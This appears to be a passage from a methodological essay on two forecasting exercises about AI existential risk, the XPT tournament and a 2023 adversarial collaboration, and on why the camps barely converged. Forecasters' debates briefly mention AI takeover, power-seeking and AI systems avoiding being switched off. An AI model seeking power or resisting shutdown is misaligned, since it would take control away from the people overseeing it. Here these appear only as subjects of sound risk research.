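The superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Their scores may therefore reflect how well they know each other. It is also not known whether people with high reciprocal scores forecast more accurately over decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were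 almost equally accurate on the short-run questions that have resolved.

The link between low estimates and high scores could arise even if no participant understood the others' views. Suppose that everyone assumed others thought as they did. Someone whose own estimate was 0.3% would predict the superforecasters' median almost perfectly, while someone at 20% would be far from both groups' medians and so would score worse.

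There is some evidence that this happened. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. They connect this with a tendency to look for confirming evidence. One would also expect this overestimate from people whose friends and colleagues are unusually worried.

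### Changes between the first stage and the last

In the private forecasts of the first stage, the median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5%, and the median AI expert put it at 6%. By the end, these estimates had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 only because the experts lowered their estimate, since the superforecasters moved slightly further from the experts' starting point. If both groups had been absorbing each other's evidence, as in the model of two forecasters who pool what they know, the superforecasters' estimate should have risen.

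However, comparing the first stage with the last cannot separate the effect of talking to like-minded people from the effect of talking to the other group. The superforecasters might have lowered their forecasts from 0.5% to a hypothetical 0.3% after talking among themselves, then raised them to 0.38% after hearing from the experts. In that case the experts' arguments had an effect, but the earlier drop hid it. Or the superforecasters might have stayed at 0.5% until they met the experts, found the arguments weaker than expected, and lowered their forecasts to 0.38%. The overall change would be the same in both cases, but the implications for selective exposure would be opposite.

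Karger puts little weight on the narrowing. He says news during those months might have reassured the experts by drawing attention to work on AI safety. The change is statistically significant only if the forecasts are independent, and they are not, because participants spent months reading their teammates' reasoning. The shorter-run questions don't help either, because too few people answered them both early and late, which Karger calls a flaw in the project.

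Outside reviewers of the institute's original report asked for further statistical measures and more formal inference in several open reviews, including The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024). The Unjournal later used an AI model to compare that report with the published paper. According to that comparison, the request had not been met, though The Unjournal added that the reviewers or the model could be mistaken.

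Neither discussion nor the events soon after the tournament changed many minds. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few of the forecasters whether they wanted to revise their answers. Alexander reports in *The Extinction Tournament* that they mostly did not.

### How much each group saw of the other

Many participants left before the end. A commenter on the institute's announcement gives the drop-out rates as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, which would have left about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. If AI experts left at the same rate as other experts, only about 16 stayed to the end, or one for every four or five superforecasters. Experts in other fields could not easily replace the AI experts who left. One biology expert recalled that he had little to contribute on the AI questions, so he had just gone along with what everyone else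 was predicting.

Drop-out also affects what the final medians mean. The AI medians include 88 of the 89 superforecasters. If 17 of the 89 dropped out, at least 16 of those 88 did not finish the tournament. Anyone who left before the two groups met counts as unpersuaded, even though nobody from the other group had tried to persuade them.

Karger agrees that drop-out is a big problem for measuring changes of mind, and that it could make the tournament look less persuasive than it was. He worries less about the final forecasts, because the people who stayed changed little and he thinks those who left were probably even less likely to change. That is plausible for people who left because the subject bored them. It is harder to know whether it holds for a busy AI researcher who might have had a lot to tell the superforecasters and might have learned something from them.

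One participant recalled that the organisers required some forum activity in the first team stage but none by the time experts and superforecasters met, when everyone had already been taking part for months. He thought that fading effort and incentives contributed to the lack of convergence. He later added that other causes, including both groups' biases, mattered more, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. If so, the early discussion among like-minded people may have hindered convergence by giving participants a side to defend.

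Participation varied from team to team. One participant estimated that only about a third of their team joined the discussion at all. Another found that most of the best discussions came in the later stages, so fatigue did not spoil every exchange between the groups.

The format was slow. Damien Laird, who took part, had often changed his mind in conversation but could not remember ever doing so in a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart. Throughout the tournament he wanted to set up calls to examine the assumptions behind the disagreements. Another participant said in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that one pandemic forecast had taken him about 90 minutes. His teammates often took more than a week to reply, and by then he had forgotten his reasoning and had to reconstruct it from notes. He found most people's notes hasty and hard to read, and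 he never felt any connection with his teammates, a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. He thought teams of three to five would have worked better.

It also matters who made the arguments. McCluskey, whose account Alexander quotes in *The Extinction Tournament*, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. He "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning", though he saw only a small fraction of the participants. A participant from the opposite camp complained that most of the people who were concerned about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with serious criticism of their arguments.

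Neither man is neutral, and each might have rated expertise more highly if it supported his own view. But if both are even partly right, many superforecasters never heard the case for AI risk from someone who knew the technology well, and many concerned participants never had to answer a well-informed critic. Alexander suspected that some of the "AI experts" might have worked on things like robot arms and also been new to the arguments about extinction. He doubted that even a smart person could understand the topic in a couple of months while working on a dozen other questions.

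McCluskey did have one success, with a man who thought it was a great mystery how an AI system could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the man came to think that the problem might be solvable. McCluskey guessed that the man had similar doubts that he never described. Many superforecasters also suspected that recent progress was the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before, and McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. The right information could evidently change someone's mind on a particular point, but it took a patient exchange to find out what that information was, and the tournament left little time for one.

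Selective exposure on biological risk was partly a result of the tournament's rules. Hadshar explains that the institute's funders worried that public discussion of biological threats could give dangerous people ideas, so the organisers moved the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament and into a survey afterwards. The biology expert who went along with others on AI had given higher estimates of biological risk than the superforecasters, because synthetic biology might offer new ways to kill large numbers of people. He could not convince them, partly because he was not free to describe what he had in mind. The same restriction may have slightly weakened the case for AI risk, since one common argument is that AI systems could help to make biological weapons.

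According to the Forecasting Research Institute, few minds changed even among the most active participants. This is the strongest evidence against blaming the lack of convergence on poor engagement. If lack of contact were the main obstacle, these participants should have changed their views more than the rest. The comparison is imperfect because participants chose how active to be, and those with the firmest opinions may have written the most. Active participants may also have explained their own views without learning much about anyone else's.

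Karger followed the discussions as they happened and found good and bad engagement in every group. He says some conversations were excellent and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they did not understand. In some exchanges, an expert would cite Ord's estimates, a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the two would keep repeating their arguments. In others, someone would point out a fact that a teammate had forgotten, and the teammate would agree and revise.

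Karger's main reply to the critics is that one can say of any study that participants should have spent more time or argued better. He believes the XPT got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any earlier study of these risks. This is a fair defence of the tournament as a survey of informed opinion. It gives less support to the inference about selective exposure, which requires that each group absorbed most of what the other knew. The XPT could have improved on every earlier study and still not achieved that. Karger says the structure may not have been well suited to bringing people together. If he ran it again, he would ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. He also suggests that opponents might do better on a call, with someone to help them find the source of their disagreement.

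## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The institute designed its second exercise partly to answer the complaint that XPT participants had engaged too little with each other and with the case for AI risk. From 1 April to 31 May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran a much smaller study that covered only AI and gave participants moderators, video calls and more time.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction and any collapse lasting at least a million years in which either fewer than a million people remained or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year. Participants forecast this at the start and could revise their answers during the study. The researchers published their full report in March 2024 and a peer-reviewed version in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

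### Who took part

The 11 skeptics came from the XPT, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The researchers chose people who had explained their forecasts well and worked well with others.

The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The institute wanted people who would probably forecast more than 10% and could present the case for concern clearly. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the study, then searched more widely, including at the research organisations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of these recruits also had strong public records of forecasting short-run events.

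The boundary between the camps was less sharp than their names suggest. Two skeptics started above 1% (at 3% and 1.5%), and two concerned participants started below 10% (at 9% and 4%). By the end, the most worried skeptic was at 2% and the least worried concerned participant was at 2.4%. One skeptic, whom the researchers call Blake, objected to being called a skeptic, because Blake worried about AI but thought extinction much less likely than the other camp did.

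The two skeptics who began above 1% had both been below it in the XPT. The new, broader definition may explain the difference, as may OpenAI's release of GPT-4 a few weeks before the study began. The preparatory reading may also have changed the minds of skeptics who finished it before making a first forecast. The study would have missed that change because it measured movement only from the first forecast onwards.

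### Eight weeks of forecasting and argument

The researchers asked participants to work 3 to 10 hours a week for eight weeks, or 24 to 80 hours in total, and paid them by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, while the median concerned participant worked 31. Part of the difference came from preparation that the institute arranged only for the skeptics, which included reading and three one-hour question sessions with AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Open Philanthropy. The skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations.

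Most of the debate took place on an online forum. Moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call of about an hour with one member of the other camp. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. A moderator steered most calls. On this schedule, each person had four calls, and so met at most four of their eleven opponents.

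Cruxes took up much of the remaining time. Participants and staff suggested about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into forecasting questions meant to take about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on each of four more detailed questions. Someone who kept to these times would have spent nine and a half hours on the forecasts and four on calls. That left the median concerned participant about 17 hours, or two a week, for everything else, including reading and writing on the forum. Few XPT participants are likely to have spent this much time on AI.

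In one detailed forum exchange, Kim, a skeptic, argued that AI systems able to do AI research would not necessarily cause explosive progress. Kim reasoned that a shortage of intelligence could not be holding back companies such as OpenAI, because they employed only a few hundred researchers although the world has millions of very clever people. Xander, a concerned participant, replied that finding and training good researchers takes years, whereas a company could run AI researchers at a tiny fraction of the cost. Xander added that the money spent on training GPT-4 would pay for running millions of copies of it. Dean, another skeptic, was 90% confident that OpenAI could not run millions of copies continuously, because that would probably take more than a tenth of all the data-centre chips sold in the previous year.

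Critics had said the XPT lacked this kind of exchange. Each participant responded to a specific claim, and they brought in facts the others might not have known. But the institute chose which exchanges to publish, so the typical one may have been worse. In another published thread, a moderator put the concerned side's arguments to Blake, so a skeptic could hear those arguments at length without hearing them from someone who believed them.

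### How the forecasts moved

The two camps' forecasts of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 changed as follows:

| | Concerned, start | Concerned, end | Skeptical, start | Skeptical, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Highest | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |
| Lowest | 4% | 2.4% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |

The medians moved slightly towards each other, but the skeptics' mean fell, moving further from the concerned camp's starting point. (The eleven final forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues list for the concerned camp average 23.4%, slightly below the mean they report.)

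The same participant gave the concerned camp's median forecast at the start and at the end, so the fall from 25% to 20% was that one person's revision. The participant explained that people had taken the risk more seriously in recent months than the participant had expected. The skeptic whose final forecast was the median had gone from 0.10% to 0.12%. That skeptic had become less certain about how AI would develop, and thought people might come to depend on it too much to restrict it.

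The wording of the question explains part of the gap between the camps. The institute also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned camp and 1% among the skeptics, a ratio of 32, compared with well over 100 for existential catastrophe. Many of the skeptics found a vast disaster easier to imagine than one from which humanity would never recover, though they still thought a vast disaster very unlikely.

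### Why the concerned participants lowered their estimates

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, five kept them the same and nobody raised theirs. If each of the six had been equally likely to go up or down, there would have been only a 3% chance of all six moving the same way. Something probably pushed them down, but by their own accounts it was mostly not the skeptics:

| Participant | Start | End | Reason given |
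|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 55% | AI might take over without humans dying out at once |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | Growing public concern made a slowdown or halt in AI development more likely |
| 6 | 25% | 20% | People had taken the risk more seriously than expected |
| 7 | 22.9% | 17.5% | Early humans' record of wiping out related species looked less bleak |
| 8 | 21% | 18% | The EU and US seemed somewhat likely to adopt useful regulation |
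| 11 | 4% | 2.4% | None |

Participants 2, 6 and 8 all attributed their revisions to the response of the public or policymakers to AI, which had grown much stronger since the release of GPT-4. These changes made up 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the camp's forecasts fell, and Participant 2's alone made up 30. Participant 2 mentioned a public statement about AI risk that many leading figures in the field had just signed. All three could have read the same news and made the same revisions without taking part in the study.

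Participant 1 did credit the forum and the quick forecasts, but had moved about 10 points from extinction to an AI takeover that humans survive, at least for a while, and so was not much less worried about AI. Participant 7 had used the disappearance of other human species after *Homo sapiens* arrived as a guide to what happens when a more intelligent species appears, and then found evidence that the record was less grim. This participant did change their mind about the risk itself, but it is unclear from the published explanation whether a skeptic supplied the evidence.

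These reasons are self-reports, and people do not always know what changed their minds. For example, the researchers count Participant 8's revision among those caused by policy responses, but the participant attributed it to "thinking a bit more deeply" about regulation, which had hardly featured in their original reasoning. Several skeptics had been arguing that the other camp underestimated how strongly society would react to a dangerous technology. Participant 8 may have absorbed that argument and then seen it confirmed in the news.

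Rosenberg and colleagues point out another reason for caution. Many concerned participants expected particular AI policies to change their estimates very little, yet some of the same group then lowered their estimates because of policy developments. If people can't predict what will change their estimates, their explanations afterwards may not be reliable either.

### Why the skeptics went both ways

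Of the eleven skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one kept the same number and one corrected a typo in the original forecast. The changes show no clear direction. Several people changed their answer more than once, so the same participant can have different overall estimates on different questions in *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public collection of the study's anonymised forecasts and code. Comparing only the starting and final figures can miss changes that later cancelled out.

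The skeptic who began at 3% is an example. This participant raised one part of their estimate after discussing instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off, and after learning that someone whose name the researchers withheld thought the risk was much higher than the participant had assumed. After the study formally ended, they kept thinking and went down to 2%, partly because new regulation seemed likely to restrict open-source work, which might stall AI progress.

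The same political developments lowered forecasts in both camps. Some concerned participants thought regulation would make powerful AI safer, while one skeptic thought it made powerful AI less likely to arrive.

The largest lasting rise by a skeptic, in percentage points, was from 0.4% to 1.1%. This skeptic had come to worry that conflict might be likely while AI systems were gaining control over humans but were not yet clearly superior. They also gave more weight to the possibility that an AI would have no connection with humans. Both ideas resemble arguments the concerned camp was making, so this may be the best example of successful persuasion in the study, although the participant didn't say where the ideas came from. No other skeptic rose past 1%. The superforecaster David Mathers wrote in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary that he would have seen the exercise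 quite differently if the superforecasters had all gone up to 1% or 2%.

Other revisions had little to do with AI. One skeptic doubled their forecast because most people's were higher, but still finished at 0.02%, below their starting point of 0.1%. Another raised theirs after noticing that a collapse leading to extinction after 2100 would count as an existential catastrophe. While preparing for a call with an opponent, this participant worked out that an economy below $1 trillion would mean the death of about 85% of humanity, and reversed part of the increase. A third had put the risk at one in 100 million. On a call, this skeptic said there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, and then realised that the forecast must already be too low. They multiplied it by ten and later by ten again, and admitted that the second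 increase had very little logic behind it.

Five of the 22 participants (Participant 1 and four of the skeptics) mentioned a discussion, a call or other people's forecasts when explaining a revision. None clearly reported a lasting move towards the other camp because of an argument from someone in it. About a third of the scholars whom Isch and colleagues surveyed reported some change in belief, but those scholars had new experimental results to respond to, which these participants lacked.

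### Restating the other side's case

In the final survey, where participants gave the best three arguments on each side, many of the two camps' answers match closely:

| Argument | From the side that holds it | From the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction needs many steps | "It will take a series of outcomes to achieve extinction" (Flint, skeptical) | "Extinction looks conjunctive" (Yael, concerned) |
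| It is hard to kill everyone | "Extinction or near-extinction is really hard" (James, skeptical) | "Killing everyone is _really_ hard" (Pascal, concerned) |
| Nobody knows how to give AI the right goals | "Alignment is really hard for many reasons" (Ume, concerned) | "Alignment is unsolved/unsolvable" (Kim, skeptical) |

"Conjunctive" means that several things would all have to happen. Blake went further and wrote part of the concerned side's case in the voice of an irritated member of that camp, complaining about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness". People who can do this have evidently listened to their opponents. The results make it hard to believe that either camp had never heard the other's main points.

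Both sides, however, missed some of the other's arguments. Lawsen had noticed that the skeptics left out the argument that survival would require many things to go right. Two of the six arguments on the researchers' list of the skeptics' own arguments have no clear counterpart in the concerned camp's version. One is that there is too little evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and the other is that 2100 is too soon for AI to become that dangerous. A few concerned participants touched on these points in their individual answers, but the omissions are still important because the researchers concluded that the timing of AI progress and the goals of AI systems were central to the disagreement.

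The skeptics also wrote that the concerned camp argued for taking precautions against extreme dangers even if they are unlikely, an argument its members rarely made themselves. This is a reason for caution but not for a higher forecast, so a skeptic who put the risk at 0.1% could accept it completely without changing that number. Some skeptics may therefore have thought their opponents were urging precaution against a small risk, when those opponents were arguing that the risk was large.

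The summaries also reveal little about how strong participants thought each argument was, because no entry in the lists includes a number. A person who expects AI developers to fail and a person who expects them to succeed after a struggle can both write that alignment is hard. They differ on how hard they think it is, and the survey had no question about that. Participants also took the survey only at the end. The skeptics had already spent months on the XPT and might have written equally good summaries on the first day, so the survey can't show how much they learned from the study.

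The researchers did not ask participants during the study whether they felt understood, but they did ask for their general opinion of the other group. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Most participants evidently found their opponents worth talking to, but they may still have thought their opponents missed the point.

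### An argument between Eve and Wesley

One published exchange shows how this could happen. Eve, a skeptic, posted an essay by Andrei Plakhov, an AI specialist at the Russian technology company Yandex. The essay responds to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system told to make as many paper clips as possible kills everyone to get more resources. He argued that engineers do not give real systems unlimited goals. They use regularisation, a technique that makes a simple or modest solution part of the goal. In his view, a real system would try to make plenty of paper clips with limited time and resources, so a plan to convert the whole planet would score worse than an ordinary one. The system might still steal or cause fatal accidents, but it would have no reason to end the world.

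Wesley, from the concerned camp, answered 16 days later that Plakhov was attacking a view most worried AI researchers don't hold. Those researchers thought an advanced AI system would know what people wanted but might not care. Wesley also cited a mathematical paper by the AI researcher Alex Turner, which showed that a tendency to seek power does not depend on unlimited goals. Wesley thought the most interesting question was whether theft and law-breaking by an AI system differ in kind from the behaviour that would cost humans control of the world, since a powerful enough system might need only ordinary theft and law-breaking to bring that about.

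Eve replied that Wesley was pattern-matching instead of engaging, and that the papers Wesley had cited did not address regularisation. Wesley answered that the Turner result covered a very wide range of systems, including the kind Plakhov had described, and suspected that Eve had only searched the paper for the word "regularisation". Almost three weeks after Eve's first post, each thought the other had not dealt with the main point.

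Eve and Wesley had both read the same essay and discussed the same paper, and each probably understood what the other had said. They disagreed about whether a theorem on idealised agents applies to real AI systems. To settle that, they would have needed a shared view of how modern AI training works, which takes much longer to acquire than a list of arguments. This favours the view that the camps differ more in judgement than in what they have read. But it is also compatible with selective exposure over a longer period, because they may have learned from different teachers and colleagues what counts as a realistic model of an AI system.

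### How strong a test it was

The study was a much better test than the XPT of whether hearing the case for concern would change the skeptics' minds. Supporters of that case had chosen the skeptics' reading, and the funder's staff had recommended or approved the people who argued it. But, as Lawsen had objected, the institute had selected these skeptics for their disagreement.

The researchers' other selection criteria could have made participants either more or less likely to change their minds. They picked skeptics who were collaborative and gave good reasons, and such people may be more open to persuasion than most. They picked concerned participants who could represent that side well, and someone invited to represent a view may find it awkward to abandon it. Participants also wrote about the "risk-concerned team" and the "risk-skeptic team", so at least some of them saw themselves as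 members of a side.

The test was weaker for the concerned camp, whose members had no matching reading list or question sessions. Only two of their 11 opponents were domain experts, and some of the others admitted the limits of their technical knowledge. Blake, for example, wrote that a question about the price of computing power was completely outside his or her expertise, and invited corrections. The concerned participants heard a good deal about forecasting, history and how slowly societies adopt new technology, but they may have heard much less of the best technical case against their view.

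Open Philanthropy's role also narrowed the range of views. It funded the study, its staff suggested many of the concerned participants and the skeptics' reading, and it supplied one of the outside specialists. This was a sensible response to the complaint that the XPT lacked good advocates, since the people most worried about AI could hardly object to these choices. But the skeptics mainly encountered the case for concern as one network of researchers and funders made it, and another version might have been more persuasive or less persuasive to them.

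With 11 people on each side, a single participant could move a group's median, as happened in the concerned camp. The study also had no control group of similar people who made the same forecasts in April and June without otherwise taking part. If the forecasts of concerned people in such a group had also fallen by about five points, the study itself would probably have changed nothing. But a control group might also have revealed an effect that the news had hidden. For example, GPT-4 might have made the skeptics more worried while the discussions reassured them, and the two changes could have cancelled out.

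The limitations that Rosenberg and colleagues list are mainly the difficulty of forecasting the distant future and of saying how one would react to events that have not yet happened. The list does not include the selection of skeptics, the one-sided preparation or the missing control group. The researchers do suggest that future collaborations might achieve more with fewer participants who work especially well together, more background research and time together in person.

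The one-sided preparation matters most for the question of selective exposure, because some skeptics thought the concerned camp was the one avoiding opposing views. Asked for the skeptics' best arguments, Blake wrote that the concerned team spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". The study tested that suspicion with four video calls per person and whatever the concerned participants chose to read on the forum.

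## How much the camps converged, and by what measure

During the XPT, the gap between the AI experts' and the superforecasters' median forecasts of extinction more than halved in percentage points, although Karger and colleagues concluded that neither side "materially moved the other's views". In the 2023 study, the gap between the camps shrank by a fifth. Both changes look much smaller in log-odds, so any claim that the camps hardly converged needs to specify the scale.

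### Three scales for one gap

The table compares the medians at the start and end of each exercise. The XPT figures are for extinction from AI by 2100, and the 2023 figures are for existential catastrophe.

| Gap between medians | 2023 start | 2023 end | Fall | XPT start | XPT end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% | 5.5 | 2.6 | 52% |
| Log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | 8% | 2.54 | 2.09 | 18% |
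| Ratio of probabilities | 250 | 167 | 33% | 12 | 7.9 | 34% |

Percentage points suit most practical decisions, because the expected harm from a catastrophe rises in proportion to its probability. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should care far more about a fall from 25% to 20% than about a rise from 0.10% to 0.12%. For the same reason, large relative changes in skeptics' forecasts look small on this scale. If a skeptic went from 0.1% to 1%, their estimate would be ten times as high, but the gap between the camps would shrink by less than 4% in percentage points, compared with 40% in log-odds.

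The ratio between the camps' forecasts can make them look closer to agreement than they are. It fell by a third, from 250 to 167, but would have to fall by a third almost thirteen more times to reach 1, the point at which the camps agree. The ratio also depends on the outcome being forecast. At the end of the 2023 study, the median skeptic thought catastrophe 167 times less likely than the median concerned participant did, but thought avoiding it only 1.25 times more likely.

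Log-odds are the best scale for testing selective exposure because independent pieces of evidence add together on that scale. If most of the 5.81-unit gap between the camps' medians came from evidence that only one camp had seen, a full exchange should have closed more than half of it, or about 2.9 units. The gap shrank by 0.47 units, with the concerned camp moving 0.29 and the skeptics 0.18.

### What the medians hide

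With eleven people in a camp, the median is one person's forecast, and averaging everyone's log-odds gives different answers. The following figures use the individual forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues published:

| 2023 gap in log-odds | Start | End | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians | 5.81 | 5.34 | 8% |
| Medians, had the middle concerned participant stayed at 25% | 5.81 | 5.63 | 3% |
| Averages of all participants | 7.23 | 5.99 | 17% |
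| Averages, with one typo corrected | 6.60 | 5.99 | 9% |
| Averages, without the two tiniest forecasts | 4.74 | 4.57 | 4% |

More than half of the narrowing in the medians therefore came from one revision, which the participant traced to outside events.

The 17% figure depends heavily on two skeptics with very small forecasts. One of them corrected a typo, changing the forecast to one in a million. The published table lists the original forecast as one in a billion, although the participant described it as one in ten million. Using the table's figure, the correction counts as a move of 6.9 in log-odds, more than the initial distance between the camps' medians. The other skeptic moved by 4.6 and had trouble deciding how many zeros to write. Without these two, the skeptics' average fell slightly, and the remaining 4% convergence came entirely from the concerned camp.

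Rounding causes similar trouble with less extreme forecasts. Someone who rounds to the nearest tenth of a percent will write 0.1% for anything between 0.05% and 0.15%. That range covers 1.1 in log-odds, over twice the measured convergence of the medians. One skeptic started at 0.2%, then worked through a series of questions by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that break the risk into steps. This gave an answer about a hundred times lower. The skeptic said they had been "hedging up", partly because they disliked forecasting 0% and thought they shouldn't use so many significant digits. They then halved their forecast to 0.1%, still far above the answer they had calculated.

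The medians also understate how much the skeptics changed their views, because the changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Excluding the typo, the typical skeptic's odds changed by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 1.2 for the typical concerned participant.

### Learning without converging

People can learn from each other's material, or from the same news, without their forecasts converging. If GPT-4's release had convinced everyone to triple their odds of catastrophe, both camps would have changed their forecasts considerably, but the gap between them in log-odds would still be 5.81.

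The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in his book *Persuasion in Parallel* that people normally respond to political information this way. Opposing groups move in the direction of the information by similar amounts, so they stay about as far apart as before. In Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment on capital punishment, by contrast, the two groups became more convinced of their opposing positions.

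In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark, Tetlock and colleagues (2025) brought together psychologists who disagreed about which political groups are most rigid. They considered 44 measures of rigidity and found only one that everybody accepted, which was how little people revise a belief when they see evidence. In two studies with 6,181 Americans, conservatives revised their beliefs less than liberals did, but only by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. People with extreme views also revised slightly less than moderates. If the same holds for AI risk, choosing participants from the two ends of the range would have made them only a little harder to persuade.

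In the XPT, the two camps seem to have moved partly in parallel. Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median fell by 0.72 in log-odds and the superforecasters' by 0.28. In the 2023 study, the camps' medians moved towards each other, but when the two smallest forecasts are excluded, both camps' averages fell, by 0.27 for the concerned and 0.10 for the skeptics. The skeptics' changes varied so much that their average fall could easily be chance.

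Camps that exchange one-sided evidence should move towards each other, as in the model of two forecasters who pool what they know. Movement in the same direction would instead suggest that they were responding to something new to both, such as the public reaction to GPT-4. We couldn't tell from that movement whether they had already absorbed each other's older arguments, so we couldn't tell whether those arguments had divided them.

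A skeptic could also have learned from both sides and ended with the same forecast they started with. The skeptics read the case for concern, but they also spent weeks reading and writing arguments against it. At least two raised their forecasts during the study and later reversed some or all of the increase. So a small net change is compatible with a good deal of learning, if the new arguments on each side were about equally strong. Selective exposure gives no reason to expect that balance in people who had previously heard mostly one side.

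### Regression, news and the missing control group

Groups chosen for extreme views can converge without learning anything. A person's forecast depends on a lasting belief and on passing influences, such as how they read the question that day. People who give an extreme answer once therefore tend to give a less extreme one the next time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If two rounds of forecasts have a correlation of r, groups picked from opposite ends of the first round will on average be r times as far apart in the second. A correlation of 0.92 would be enough to narrow the gap by 8%.

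The 2023 study probably avoided most of this effect, because the institute chose participants by what it already knew of their views. Most of the regression should therefore have happened before their first forecasts in the study. That regression may be one reason four participants started outside the range expected of their camp. It cannot explain much of the narrowing in the XPT either, because the organisers did not choose participants for their views on AI.

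Passing influences probably had a large effect on the forecasts, though. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would revise their estimates if AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question, their answers made it one of the strongest warning signs on the list. When they spent about an hour, the median participant said such events would make existential catastrophe less likely. A five-point change over eight weeks needs no special explanation if an extra fifty minutes can reverse the direction of a forecast.

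A randomised control group would help to separate the effect of the exchange from other influences on the forecasts. The institute could have recruited 22 people for each camp and randomly assigned half of each camp to the full programme. The others would have made the same forecasts in April and June without seeing the forum or joining the calls. News, regression to the mean and answering the question twice should affect both halves about equally. The effect of the exchange would be how much the gap between the camps narrowed among participants, minus how much it narrowed among the others.

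A third group of participants could have read the other side's best material without discussing it. If they changed their forecasts as much as the full participants did, reading would have been enough. If only the full participants changed theirs, conversation, trust or social pressure must have mattered too. This comparison would bear directly on selective exposure, whose effect a single before-and-after measurement can't separate from that of the rest of the programme.

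Such an experiment would still have been too small to detect subtle effects. With eleven skeptics in each half, and changes as varied as those of the nine skeptics without minuscule forecasts, the exchange would have had to roughly double the skeptics' odds for anyone to confidently distinguish its effect from chance. But if selective exposure were the main cause of the disagreement, and the exchange conveyed everything the skeptics had missed, the effect should have been much larger and detectable even in a small experiment.

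The lack of a control group makes the small measured convergence hard to explain, but it is unlikely to have hidden a large effect of the exchange. If the exchange had closed half the gap between the medians, something else would have had to push the camps back apart by a factor of about eleven in odds during the same eight weeks. News can affect two groups differently, but hardly that much, and the participants mentioned nothing of the kind in their explanations. The premise that the estimates did not come much closer is well supported for the 2023 study, but less so for the XPT, where the gap narrowed more and many participants left.

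### Is so little convergence unusual?

The camps converged little by the standard of Delphi panels. In a Delphi panel, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see an anonymous summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts' estimates usually draw closer together, but some of that narrowing may come from people conforming to the group without learning anything about the subject.

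There was little of this in the 2023 study. Two skeptics gave other people's higher estimates as a reason for raising their own, but both finished lower than they started. Participants also had no natural point to move towards, because the organisers had chosen two groups that disagreed, which is not usual for a Delphi panel. The median of all 22 forecasts was 3.5% at the start and 2.2% at the end, in the gap between the highest skeptic forecast and the lowest concerned one.

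Adversarial collaborations are a closer comparison, and participants in them normally keep their views. Isch and colleagues knew of none in which one side had openly admitted a thorough defeat. When scholars in their survey reported a change, they said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved towards them. Five complained that the opponent had not moved enough. One participant said that people don't change their minds much, but "just open them a little wider". An arbiter who had overseen several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought that the results had not yet warranted it. The survey did not measure beliefs before and after the collaborations, so it has no percentage to compare with the 8%.

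Researchers in longer collaborations have not changed sides either. In *How do scientific views change?*, Nelson Cowan and colleagues (2020) described several years of joint experiments by three laboratories with different theories of working memory, the small amount of information people can hold in mind at once. They concluded that such work will not usually make senior researchers abandon their favoured theories, though it can lead them to versions that are more alike. In 2025 a consortium published a test of two leading theories of consciousness, whose supporters had committed to predictions beforehand. The results contradicted some predictions of each theory, but neither side gave up its theory.

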